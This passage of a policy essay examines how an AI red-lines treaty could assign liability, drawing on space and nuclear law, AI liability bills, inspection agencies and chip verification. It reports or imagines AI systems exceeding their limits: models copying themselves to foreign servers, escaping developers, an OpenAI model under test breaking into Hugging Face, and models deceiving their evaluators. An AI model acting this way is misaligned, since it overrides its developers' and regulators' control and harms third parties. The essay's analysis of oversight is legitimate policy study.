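Dividing liability between the state and the company would avoid making a blameless government pay. The state would owe a duty of due diligence, so it would be liable only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by companies under its jurisdiction. The company would be liable for the harm even if it was not at fault. International law already takes roughly this approach to many dangerous activities, and a minority of lawyers think Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does something similar for space.

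### Two readings of Article VI

In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Jack Wright Nelson sets out the disagreement over the phrase "national activities". On the traditional reading, the phrase covers everything that a state's nationals do in space, so the state is responsible for its companies' activities as if they were its own. On the alternative reading, it covers only conduct that general international law attributes to the state, such as the work of a government agency or of a company acting on government instructions. On this reading, the state only has to authorise and supervise other private activities.

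The text more obviously supports the traditional reading, since Article VI expressly includes non-governmental entities among those that may carry on national activities. The drafting history supports it too. Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, two NASA lawyers, wrote in 1967 that the article came almost verbatim from the Soviet draft, and that the American delegate asked only for a small wording change. The Soviet jurists Zhukov and Kolosov later explained its purpose. A state could let private companies into space if it wished, but other states should have to deal only with its government, so responsibility had to rest entirely with the state. According to Nelson, state practice also fits this reading.

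Curtis Schmeichel argued in a 2010 book that "national activities" simply means activities of the nation. Article II of the Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, and many lawyers understand that as a ban on states acquiring territory, which has little to do with what their nationals do. Steven Bartz adds that the phrase "national activities" appears only in the first sentence of Article VI, while the sentence on authorisation and supervision refers to the "activities of non-governmental entities". He infers that the duties concerning private activities are purely procedural. On this reading, the mention of non-governmental entities in the first sentence would still have some use, since it could cover a contractor flying a mission under a space agency's direction.

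The Treaty's drafting is loose, so arguments from small differences in its wording are weak. Article VI refers to "international organizations" and Article XIII to "international intergovernmental organizations", apparently meaning the same thing. States must also assure that "national activities" conform to the Treaty. If purely private activities are not national, as the alternative reading holds, they may not have to conform at all. According to a Canadian government policy brief, non-state actors lead over 70 per cent of space activities. Soviet drafters had wanted no private activity in space, so they are unlikely to have meant to leave it outside the Treaty.

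Nelson thinks the two readings would usually lead to the same result. Suppose a government licenses an arms manufacturer to test weapons on the Moon, which Article IV forbids. The government is in breach on either reading, because it cannot lawfully authorise what it may not do itself. If it instead overlooks the tests, it has probably failed to supervise. But if the government supervises properly and the company still breaks the rule, whether by accident or in secret, only the traditional reading makes the state responsible.

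For AI, that situation could be quite common. Suppose a treaty forbids self-replication, and a model that has passed every inspection copies itself to a server abroad. If the treaty followed the traditional reading of Article VI, the developer's state would be in breach as soon as the copying happened, however good its inspectors were. Under the alternative reading, other states would have to show that the regulator approved a system it should have rejected or missed something it should have noticed. The drafters of an AI treaty could specify either result in a sentence, but if they reused the wording of Article VI, the same disagreement would arise.

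The traditional reading could also give companies some influence over the law, which M.J. Durkee, whom Nelson quotes, calls "attributed lawmaking". If a company's acts count as its state's acts, a government that stays silent while the company publicly asserts a legal rule and follows it may have accepted that rule. For example, an AI developer might announce that a model copying itself to a backup server does not count as self-replication. If its government did not object, other states could later treat the announcement as evidence of what the red line means.

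In a comment on Nelson's Völkerrechtsblog essay, the legal scholar Márquez Carrasco suggests that due diligence underlies both readings. In her view, states meet their duty to authorise and supervise by requiring companies to exercise due diligence. Nelson welcomes the idea but doubts that it settles whether corporate acts count as state practice.

### What due diligence requires

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state that takes the measures reasonably expected of it has complied, even if harm follows. The International Law Commission set out what this means for dangerous activities in its 2001 articles on prevention, which are separate from its better-known articles on state responsibility from the same year.

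The Commission had first considered something closer to the space rule. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recounts the negotiations, which he led in their final stage as special rapporteur. The Commission took up the subject in 1978. Julio Barboza, the rapporteur from 1985, began with strict liability for the state where the activity took place. Critics objected that the activities were lawful. In 1994 Barboza proposed instead that the state be liable for failing in its duty of due diligence, and that the operator be liable for the harm even without any wrongful act. Some people now favour almost the same arrangement for AI.

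The 2001 articles deal only with prevention. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. It must require operators to obtain authorisation before they start, based on a risk assessment. If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it and consult them in good faith, though they have no veto. It also needs a working administration that can monitor operators. The standard of care rises with the danger and allows for a state's limited resources, but every state must exercise some minimum level of vigilance.

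A government taking the same approach to AI might license the largest training runs, examine test results before a model's release and keep inspecting the developer afterwards. It might also have to warn other governments about a model unusually good at breaking into power-grid software.

The articles would need some adaptation, however. They cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and a model that corrupts a foreign bank's records may have none. Pemmaraju reports Akiko Takano's argument that the same duties should apply to cyberattacks, and thinks the duties could gradually extend that far. The articles also concern only activities that international law does not prohibit. They would therefore suit the training and running of powerful models, while the crossing of a red line would fall under the general law of state responsibility.

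A government may also know much less about the danger than the company does. Developing countries raised this problem during the negotiations. They had in mind the Bhopal disaster, in which gas escaped from an Indian chemical plant that Union Carbide controlled from the United States. Barboza proposed in 1989 that a state should answer only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the risk, and later that the law should presume such knowledge unless the evidence showed otherwise. According to Pemmaraju, the presumption did not meet the developing countries' concerns. A country that hosts a foreign AI company's data centre could be in much the same position as India, with the building on its territory but perhaps nobody who understood the model inside. Unlike absolute liability, a duty of due diligence can take this lack of knowledge into account.

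International courts have applied the duty in cases that suggest what a claimant could gain from it. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its obligation to inform Argentina before authorising mills on a shared river. It found no breach of Uruguay's substantive obligations, so Argentina received a declaration of the procedural breach but no compensation. A government that failed to report a dangerous training run would probably face a similar judgment if the run caused no harm.

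Deep-sea mining offers a closer parallel to private AI. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, private contractors may explore the international seabed only if a state sponsors them. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that the sponsor must pay for damage its contractor causes only if the claimant proves that the state failed in its own duties and that this failure caused the damage. A state that took all necessary and appropriate measures owes nothing, even if the contractor cannot pay in full. The Chamber recognized that this could leave some damage uncompensated and suggested a trust fund to cover it.

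The Chamber also held that due diligence requires a sponsoring state to take precautions when there are plausible indications of danger, even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. This would help a claimant in an AI case, because a government could not excuse itself by pointing out that researchers still disagreed about whether models could replicate themselves.

Even so, the claimant would have to show what a foreign regulator knew, what it did and what a reasonable regulator would have done. The claimant would face the same difficulty of proof that led Crootof to strict liability, and would need the regulator's files as well as the developer's. A due diligence rule therefore does little for victims unless someone other than the state has to pay without proof of fault.

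### Operator liability in the 2006 principles and the nuclear treaties

Under the Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss, states should ensure that victims of cross-border harm receive prompt and adequate compensation. They should hold the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money is insufficient, the state should ensure that additional funds are available. Foreign victims should have access to remedies at least as good as those available to local victims. The principles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them.

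Nuclear energy has binding treaties that work in this way, chiefly the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. If a reactor accident injures people in a neighbouring country, they claim against the company that operates the reactor. They do not have to prove that the company was careless, and it pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. The claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. In return, operators may benefit from limits on how much they owe and how long victims have to claim, and they must hold insurance or other security for their liability.

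*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes three layers of compensation for nuclear accidents under the Paris Convention and the Brussels Convention that supplements it. The operator's insurance provides at least 700 million euros, the state where the reactor stands adds at least 500 million from public funds, and the member states together add at least 300 million, for a total of at least 1.5 billion. If an accident caused 2 billion euros of damage and the country had set no higher limits, victims would be 500 million short.

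The upper layers of compensation complicate the contrast between state liability and operator liability. When a private operator's insurance runs out, the Brussels Convention requires governments to contribute even if their supervision was faultless. This resembles the space rule, except that the company pays first and the governments' share is capped.

The United States adopted its own system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Tran, private insurance covered the first 50 to 65 million dollars, and the federal government guaranteed a further amount. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act capped liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Companies had been reluctant to build reactors without such protection, so the cap was partly meant to persuade them to start. AI developers have not needed the same persuasion, which weakens this argument for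 capping their liability.

Channelling has critics within nuclear law too. Tran reports that Germany and Austria contested it during the drafting of the Paris Convention. Channelling makes compensation simpler, but a negligent supplier may escape liability, and one company may owe more than it can pay. Tran doubts that channelling would transfer easily to AI. A reactor has a single operator, usually a large one, whereas an AI product may combine one company's model with another's software, and the last company in the chain may be a start-up.

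### Proposals for AI developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the nuclear liability system to AI fairly closely. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models) would be strictly and exclusively liable to third parties for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. This liability would be capped, and developers would have to insure against it.

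The definition is useful for red lines because it includes near misses. If a model escaped from its developer, damaged a few computers abroad and could easily have disabled a hospital system, the developer would have to pay for the computers even without proof of fault. But nobody would have a claim if a model crossed a red line without causing any damage.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for US state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill declares developing, training and releasing frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps) in a training run. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second,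 would take about 116 days to perform that many. The threshold is in square brackets, so each legislature can choose its own.

The bill covers only catastrophic harm. One of the following has to happen:

- at least 100 people die, or at least 500 suffer substantial injury or illness;
- the model significantly disrupts critical infrastructure;
- property damage exceeds one billion dollars within twelve months.

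Under the bill, a developer could not argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill thus denies companies an excuse that a government might present as force majeure. Like the Liability Convention, it imposes joint and several liability. If two frontier developers contributed to the model, they would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

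Under the bill, businesses that only use a model, host it or build a product on it would be exempt from liability, although other laws would still apply to them. A small company that adapted a large developer's model would usually be exempt too, because it would not meet the computing threshold. Under a separate clause, the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published, would remain liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one that somebody else caused with a modified version.

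In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a strong reason to make models safe before release. The bill neither caps liability nor requires insurance, and Trout's paper explains why that may be a mistake. A company cannot pay more than it has, so its assets limit what victims can recover even if the law sets no limit. If a developer with 30 billion dollars causes 150 billion dollars of damage, its victims can recover at most 30 billion under unlimited liability. If the law capped liability at 100 billion and required insurance for that amount, they would recover 100 billion.

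Trout also expects insurance to improve developers' behaviour. The developers that take the greatest risks may be the ones that most underestimate them, and a premium would give them an outsider's estimate before anything went wrong. Insurers might also inspect developers. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear operators' liability to third parties, regularly inspects plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also inspects them regularly. When a utility once ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's two top executives.

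This is encouraging evidence, but reactors are physical plants with known designs, and inspectors have had decades to learn about them. AI insurers would have few accidents to study and would have to work out possible causes from theory. AI's unpredictability is a reason to favor strict liability, but it also makes premiums hard to set. *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear compared with those of nuclear energy.

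Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would apply strict liability to much smaller accidents. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) relies on the existing American doctrine of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. His main example is a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable for such harm.

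The reported loss was small and consisted mainly of answers to a test of hacking ability. Nobody would have owed anything under the Future of Life Institute's bill, but under Porcaro's approach the victims could have claimed the cost of the breach without proving what a careful AI laboratory would have done. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injury or damage to property, and that applying it to data theft and financial loss would stretch it.

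Members of the US Congress have made several proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They call its liability regime ambitious but do not specify whether a victim would have to prove fault. The clause seems better suited to red lines on an AI system's behaviour than to red lines on use, because it would be hard to call a model's action unintended if a government deliberately used the model for a forbidden purpose.

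Other proposals differ in how much they would require of the victim. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue companies that develop AI, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A Senate draft would instead place a duty of care on AI companies, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In ordinary tort law, a victim claiming breach of a duty of care must show carelessness, so this would be fault-based liability. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it might prevent states from adopting a bill like the Future of Life Institute's.

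The European Union already holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly extends this liability to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a model crossed an agreed red line, its developer would struggle to argue that it was as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

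The Directive would still be of limited use after a large AI accident. Only individuals can claim, so a foreign government or a port authority could not use it. It mainly covers death, injury, lost data and damage to property that the claimant does not use exclusively for work. Manufacturers can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that absolute liability does not allow. The EU also considered an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but never adopted it.

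### Developers that cannot pay or are out of reach

The main objection to relying on developers is that strict liability does not help a victim who cannot collect damages. A company may go bankrupt long before it has paid for a disaster. It may also have no assets in the victim's country, and its home courts may refuse to enforce a foreign judgment. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, local patients can probably sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Under a rule modelled on space law, the patients' government could at least bring a claim against another government, which has a treasury and cannot be liquidated.

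Compulsory insurance is the best answer to developers' insolvency, provided that insurers will sell enough of it. Trout suggests that a liability cap far above about 200 billion dollars would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. Even that sum is more than a hundred times what the Paris and Brussels conventions guarantee. For losses that private insurers cannot cover, Trout proposes the government as insurer or guarantor.

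When a developer is beyond a victim's reach, the obstacle is partly legal, and treaties can help. The Paris Convention obliges its parties to enforce one another's final judgments on nuclear damage. The EU's product rules let a victim sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative if the manufacturer is outside the Union. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let any victim of catastrophic harm sue if people could access the model from within the state that adopted the law, so a foreigner might be able to claim in an American court. But its clause on infrastructure protects systems that matter to the United States or to the adopting state. The bill would probably not apply if a model shut down a foreign power grid but killed or injured too few people to qualify and did less than a billion dollars in property damage.

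A treaty could also require each state, as part of its own due diligence, to ensure that developers are insured and that victims abroad can sue in its courts. Claimants would avoid much of the difficulty of proving that a regulator was careless. They would only have to show that the government let a developer operate without the required cover, or that its courts turned foreign victims away. Both are usually matters of public record. The state would then owe whatever the missing insurance would have paid.

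None of this helps if the developer's country stays outside the treaty. The nuclear conventions already have that gap. Tran points out that China has reactors and belongs to neither regime. Uniform minimum amounts could also keep poorer countries out. A government without a developed insurance market might be unable to arrange 700 million euros of private cover, let alone add 500 million of its own.

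Tran therefore considers pooled compensation, in which a common fund pays victims directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people for serious vaccine injuries, including in countries with weak courts, without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for AI could pay victims without anyone first having to establish which of several companies in different countries had caused the harm. It would be especially useful when the developer was insolvent or could not be identified.

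Governments would find it harder to justify contributing to such a fund than they did for vaccines. Private companies develop most AI for profit, so taxpayers could end up covering the losses while shareholders kept the gains. Tran finds few scholars who want states to underwrite compensation fully, except where governments are closely involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. A levy on developers would answer much of this objection, but a fund that started small could run out after one large accident. Tran favours combining strict liability, pooled funds and international risk-sharing in principle, but proposes no particular institution and expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement difficult.

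Some losses could exceed the developer's assets, its insurance and any common fund combined. Either the victims would bear the remainder or the developer's state would pay it, even if the state had been diligent. The Brussels Convention has governments pay part of the remainder, up to a fixed amount. An AI treaty could do the same. Finance ministries might accept this more readily than the unlimited liability of the space rule, because they would know the most they could owe.

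## The case for prevention and verification instead of compensation

Once a treaty caps what governments can owe, a government that wants to cross a red line can treat the cap as the price. Some people therefore think that compensation of any kind is the wrong main tool because, in John Coffee's terms, it prices what a red line is meant to prohibit. They want states to concentrate on preventing crossings and on checking that nobody is preparing one.

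### Prices and prohibitions

Requiring compensation for damage without banning the activity suits rocket launches, which governments want to continue. But even unlimited liability may not stop a government from crossing an AI red line when it expects to profit. Suppose a government expects a forbidden AI system to be worth 50 billion dollars to it, and sees a one-in-ten chance that the system will do 100 billion dollars of damage abroad. The expected compensation is 10 billion dollars, so the government could intend to pay every claim and still expect to come out 40 billion ahead.

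If victims could trace the damage to its source only half the time, the expected bill would fall to 5 billion. Criminal law can address this by setting penalties well above the gain, but the Liability Convention only provides for compensation that restores the victim. International criminal law applies to individuals, so no international criminal court could convict the state.

If states only have to compensate for damage, they owe nothing when an AI system crosses a red line without causing any. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Under a treaty that forbade AI systems to enter other governments' computers without permission, this access could be a breach even if the agent damaged nothing.

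The essay on the OECD's website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, goes further than Coffee's distinction. It accepts that liability, fines and criminal penalties may address some harms, but denies that any of them can deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. This slightly overstates the case, because courts could still punish smaller failures, such as an escape that engineers contain, and the prospect of those penalties would make developers more careful in general. But the threat of a penalty for an irreversible loss of control has no force if nobody could enforce it afterwards. The objection therefore applies to any action taken after the event, whether pricing or punishment.

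### Proof before release

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Its organisers envisage enforcement at three levels. A treaty would set common rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems and impose severe penalties, and an international technical body would independently check compliance. They suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for that body.

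An earlier group of scientists had been more specific about what developers should have to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading researchers from China and Western countries. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, they proposed five red lines:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
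- unduly increasing its own power and influence;
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carrying out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The red line on deception protects the inspection system, since tests have little use if a model can reliably fool the people running them. Only the red line on cyberattacks requires actual or likely harm. A rule that only required compensation for damage would therefore miss much of what the scientists wanted to forbid.

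The Beijing group proposes that governments register the largest models and training runs, and that a country's access to global markets depend on whether its regulations pass an international audit. A country with poor regulation could then lose export earnings before any of its companies had harmed anyone, whereas compensation is owed only after harm has occurred.

Above all, the group placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The evidence could come from rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The OECD essay compares this with nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure before starting a plant, even if nobody yet knows how to design one that reliable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the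 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. A hundred reactors exactly at that limit would have about one such accident a century. If such a limit were binding, a plant that failed to meet it would stay shut, however much its electricity was worth.

AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the risk. The OECD essay considers whether developers can prove that current language models will stay within a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". One reason is that researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output. Another is that models learn by imitating people, who do not always behave safely. Average error rates are also poor evidence, because attackers search for the rare prompt that gets past the safeguards.

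Better tests would help, but Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report a disagreement about what tests should show. Luca Righetti points out that a model that can answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice make a bioweapon, and he recommends tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers of a danger. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should instead have to provide positive evidence of safety. Ideally, developers would show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil concede that this is not yet possible.

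Taken literally, the burden of proof could keep the most capable models out of use until the science improves. The OECD essay accepts this because it holds that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can manage. Many governments will find that hard to accept. Liability is more permissive, since it lets a company proceed despite uncertainty as long as someone pays for any damage. That is an advantage when the possible damage is a few billion dollars, but a serious weakness when it is more than anyone could pay.

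### The 2026 deadline

The Global Call's organisers had a fairly modest plan for meeting their own deadline. They hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a clearer list. By December, either a UN resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would start them, with a treaty to follow later.

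The campaign reports six workshops in five countries within six months, and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six areas of concern came up at every workshop, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and mass manipulation. This suggests that people who work on the subject could agree on a list. It is weaker evidence that governments could, because people who attend a workshop on red lines are probably already sympathetic to the idea.

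Governments paid more attention to AI risks in September 2026. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on them to agree on red lines and set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). A coalition of 21 countries asked for stronger oversight of the most powerful systems, but it included neither the United States nor China, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). At the Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. The United States and China did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents.

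Guterres asked in late November for a global framework within a year. The campaign's deadline was then five weeks away, so his would fall about eleven months after it.

### An agency modelled on nuclear inspection

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Simon Chesterman (2021), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, describes in some detail a possible international AI inspectorate. He calls it the International Artificial Intelligence Agency and models it on the IAEA.

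The IAEA rests on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons gave up pursuing them and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Chesterman thinks a similar bargain could work for AI. Countries that lag behind would receive some of the technology's benefits, and the leading countries would gain limits on dangerous uses before their lead disappeared and everyone had the same weapons.

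The agency would have few red lines to enforce. The main one would forbid autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, along with AI systems that pose a real risk of becoming uncontrollable. A second would require states to prevent the deployment of any AI system that nobody could trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would also set safety standards, share information about rogue systems and receive warnings of emergencies. The rule on tracing would be just as useful for compensation, since a victim who cannot identify the company behind a system will struggle to identify the liable state.

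Chesterman would give the agency a governing board like the IAEA's, a smaller group of states that meets five times a year, because a general assembly of all members meets too rarely to supervise. The agency would still depend on governments for enforcement. Even the IAEA, with around 2,500 staff and a budget of 700 million dollars, has had to rely on the Security Council in extreme cases.

The nuclear precedent is weakest on inspecting the leading powers, which is what AI oversight most needs. The IAEA's job was to verify that states without nuclear weapons did not build them, and according to its own official history, it was "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. An AI agency modeled on it might inspect every country except the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. The agency would be of little use unless those two governments let it inspect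 their developers, and Chesterman describes both as especially wary of outside constraint.

### What inspectors could find

Most recent treaty proposals focus on computing power, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's behaviour. Scholefield and colleagues found that the proposals generally set a threshold for training computation and regulate any model above it. The thresholds range from 10^21 operations, in a proposal by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI.

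Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, government AI safety institutes would examine models above the threshold during training, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would similarly let a technical body require tests of models that developers had declared. It cites the sharing of missile test data under START I, the US–Soviet arms reduction treaty, as a precedent.

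Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the verification measures in eight proposals. They divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. They think the first task is manageable because inspectors can, as a last resort, cut the power to a monitored building, and the second because very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

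Finding hidden chips is much harder. The research organisation Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the total. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Ten thousand chips could reach the 10^26-operation threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill in about four months. A hundred of the same chips could reach 10^24 operations in the same time and would fit in an ordinary office. As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes less computation, so a treaty would have to lower its threshold over time, and every reduction would make cheating easier to hide.

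Some proposals would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism that governments could use to check compliance. But algorithms are far easier to hide than data centres, and governments would have to accept close monitoring of their scientists.

Counting chips also does not show whether anyone has crossed a red line. A model trained openly and below the threshold could still copy itself without permission, and a government could use a legal model for mass surveillance. Verifying computing power limits who can build the most capable systems, but red lines on use, and many on behaviour, would need other checks.

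### Payment alongside a ban

None of the main proposals here makes states liable for damage. The Global Call and the Beijing statement contain no such rule. Chesterman calls the Liability Convention "an interesting model" but gives the proposed agency no part in compensation. Scholefield and colleagues do not include liability among the processes they review or in the treaty they recommend. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal questions and penalties, so their silence doesn't show whether they oppose liability. The other omissions are not arguments against it either. Only the OECD essay gives a reason to doubt liability, and that reason concerns irreversible loss of control, not every crossing of a red line.

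National law often combines the two instruments. A drunk driver can lose a licence, go to prison and still owe the victim compensation. Compensation works as a fee for breaking a rule only if paying it settles the whole matter, and under general international law it would not. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require a state that has broken an obligation to stop if the breach is continuing and, where circumstances call for it, to offer guarantees that it will not repeat the breach. The state must also keep obeying the rule, even after it has paid compensation.

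If a company's model copied itself to several servers and the company's state was responsible for the breach, the state would have to make the company shut down the copies and might have to guarantee closer supervision, even if there was no damage to compensate. If the treaty protected a collective interest, any party could demand this, even one the copying had not affected. Legally, these duties answer the objection about fees, but some government would have to insist on them, and Chesterman regards enforcement as international law's biggest hurdle.

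The space treaties provide for some prevention as well as compensation, since Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty obliges governments to authorise and supervise private activities. An AI treaty that copied both parts would still lack international inspectors, because neither space treaty creates a body to check how well governments supervise their companies.

Liability could also help where inspection fails. Damage may lead investigators to a data centre that satellites missed. A government that expects to pay for such damage also has a reason to search its own territory first, where it can check tax records and electricity bills. This would not help against a government hiding its own programme.

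Liability may also discourage the openness that verification needs. According to Chesterman, states resisted a proposed IAEA database of nuclear materials partly because they feared being held responsible if terrorists used their material. Chesterman also doubts that a government with a chance of escaping blame would readily report an uncontrollable AI system, and cites Moscow's initial response to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. After Chernobyl, states agreed on a treaty that requires prompt warning of nuclear accidents. An AI treaty with absolute liability would need a similar duty to warn, and probably a financial reason to obey it, such as an extra charge for damage that an earlier warning would have prevented.

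## Do states pay? The Cosmos 954 claim and the record since

In January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada with a nuclear reactor on board. The Soviet government had not warned Canada that the reactor's radioactive fuel was heading its way. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. Nobody has found a second formal claim under the Liability Convention, so most of the evidence on whether states pay comes from this one.

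### A reactor over northern Canada

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 from Baikonur on 18 September 1977. The state news agency called it a scientific satellite, but *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) explains that it belonged to a naval system that used radar to find ships and guide missiles to them. The radar needed a lot of power and a low orbit, where solar panels would have created too much drag, so the satellite carried a reactor fueled by enriched uranium. At the end of the mission, a motor was supposed to lift the reactor into an orbit where it would stay for at least 250 years. If the motor failed, the reactor was supposed to burn up in the atmosphere.

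Controllers lost the satellite on 28 October and could not raise the reactor's orbit. American trackers worked out that it would fall in late January. The United States asked the Soviet government for details on 12 and 17 January 1978 and received brief reassurances. Canada's warning came from the United States, which alerted its allies on 18 January. The governments agreed not to tell the public, since nobody could predict where the debris would land.

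On 24 January the satellite entered the atmosphere north of the Queen Charlotte Islands, off Canada's west coast, and scattered debris along a strip about 600 kilometres long. Later that day the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that his government had expected the satellite to come down on that date, perhaps near the Aleutian Islands. He said that any pollution would be insignificant and offered to send specialists. According to the Government of Canada, its officials replied that they urgently needed complete answers to their technical questions.

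On 8 February, Canada asked in writing how much fuel the reactor had held, what the fuel was made of and what shielding surrounded it. The Soviet embassy replied on 20 February without answering any of these questions, and expressed regret that Canada was searching without Soviet specialists. The Soviet Union provided some technical information on 21 March and a fuller answer on 31 May, about six weeks after the first and most expensive phase of the search had ended.

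In its statement of claim, Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning and had answered questions late, arguing that it had failed to limit the harm. The complaint did not entitle Canada to more compensation, because the Convention imposes no duty to warn and does not increase compensation when a state stays silent.

The search, known as Operation Morning Light, ran from 24 January to 20 April, then resumed after the spring thaw and continued until 15 October. According to Pietkiewicz, four Hercules aircraft with radiation detectors made 608 flights in the first two months. The cold repeatedly disabled the detectors and computers, and some ground teams landed on frozen lakes and found nothing. By the end of March the searchers had collected more than a hundred fragments weighing 65 kilograms in total. All but two of the fragments Canada recovered were radioactive, and some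 were radioactive enough to kill. Hardly any of this material came from the reactor's core. Most of the core had apparently turned into particles less than a millimetre across, which the meltwater carried away.

Canada had little trouble showing whose satellite it was. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering on it, and on 14 February 1978, within three weeks of the crash, a Soviet delegate, Academician Fedorov, acknowledged the debris in a UN subcommittee. He thereby conceded which object it came from and who had launched it, which left Canada with only the damage to prove. The Soviet embassy acknowledged the debris again in a note of 31 May. The victim of a foreign AI system would seldom have evidence this good.

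### From 14 million dollars to 3 million

Canada's statement of claim lists the cost of each phase of the search and how much of that cost Canada asked the Soviet Union to pay.

| Phase | Full cost (C$) | Claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
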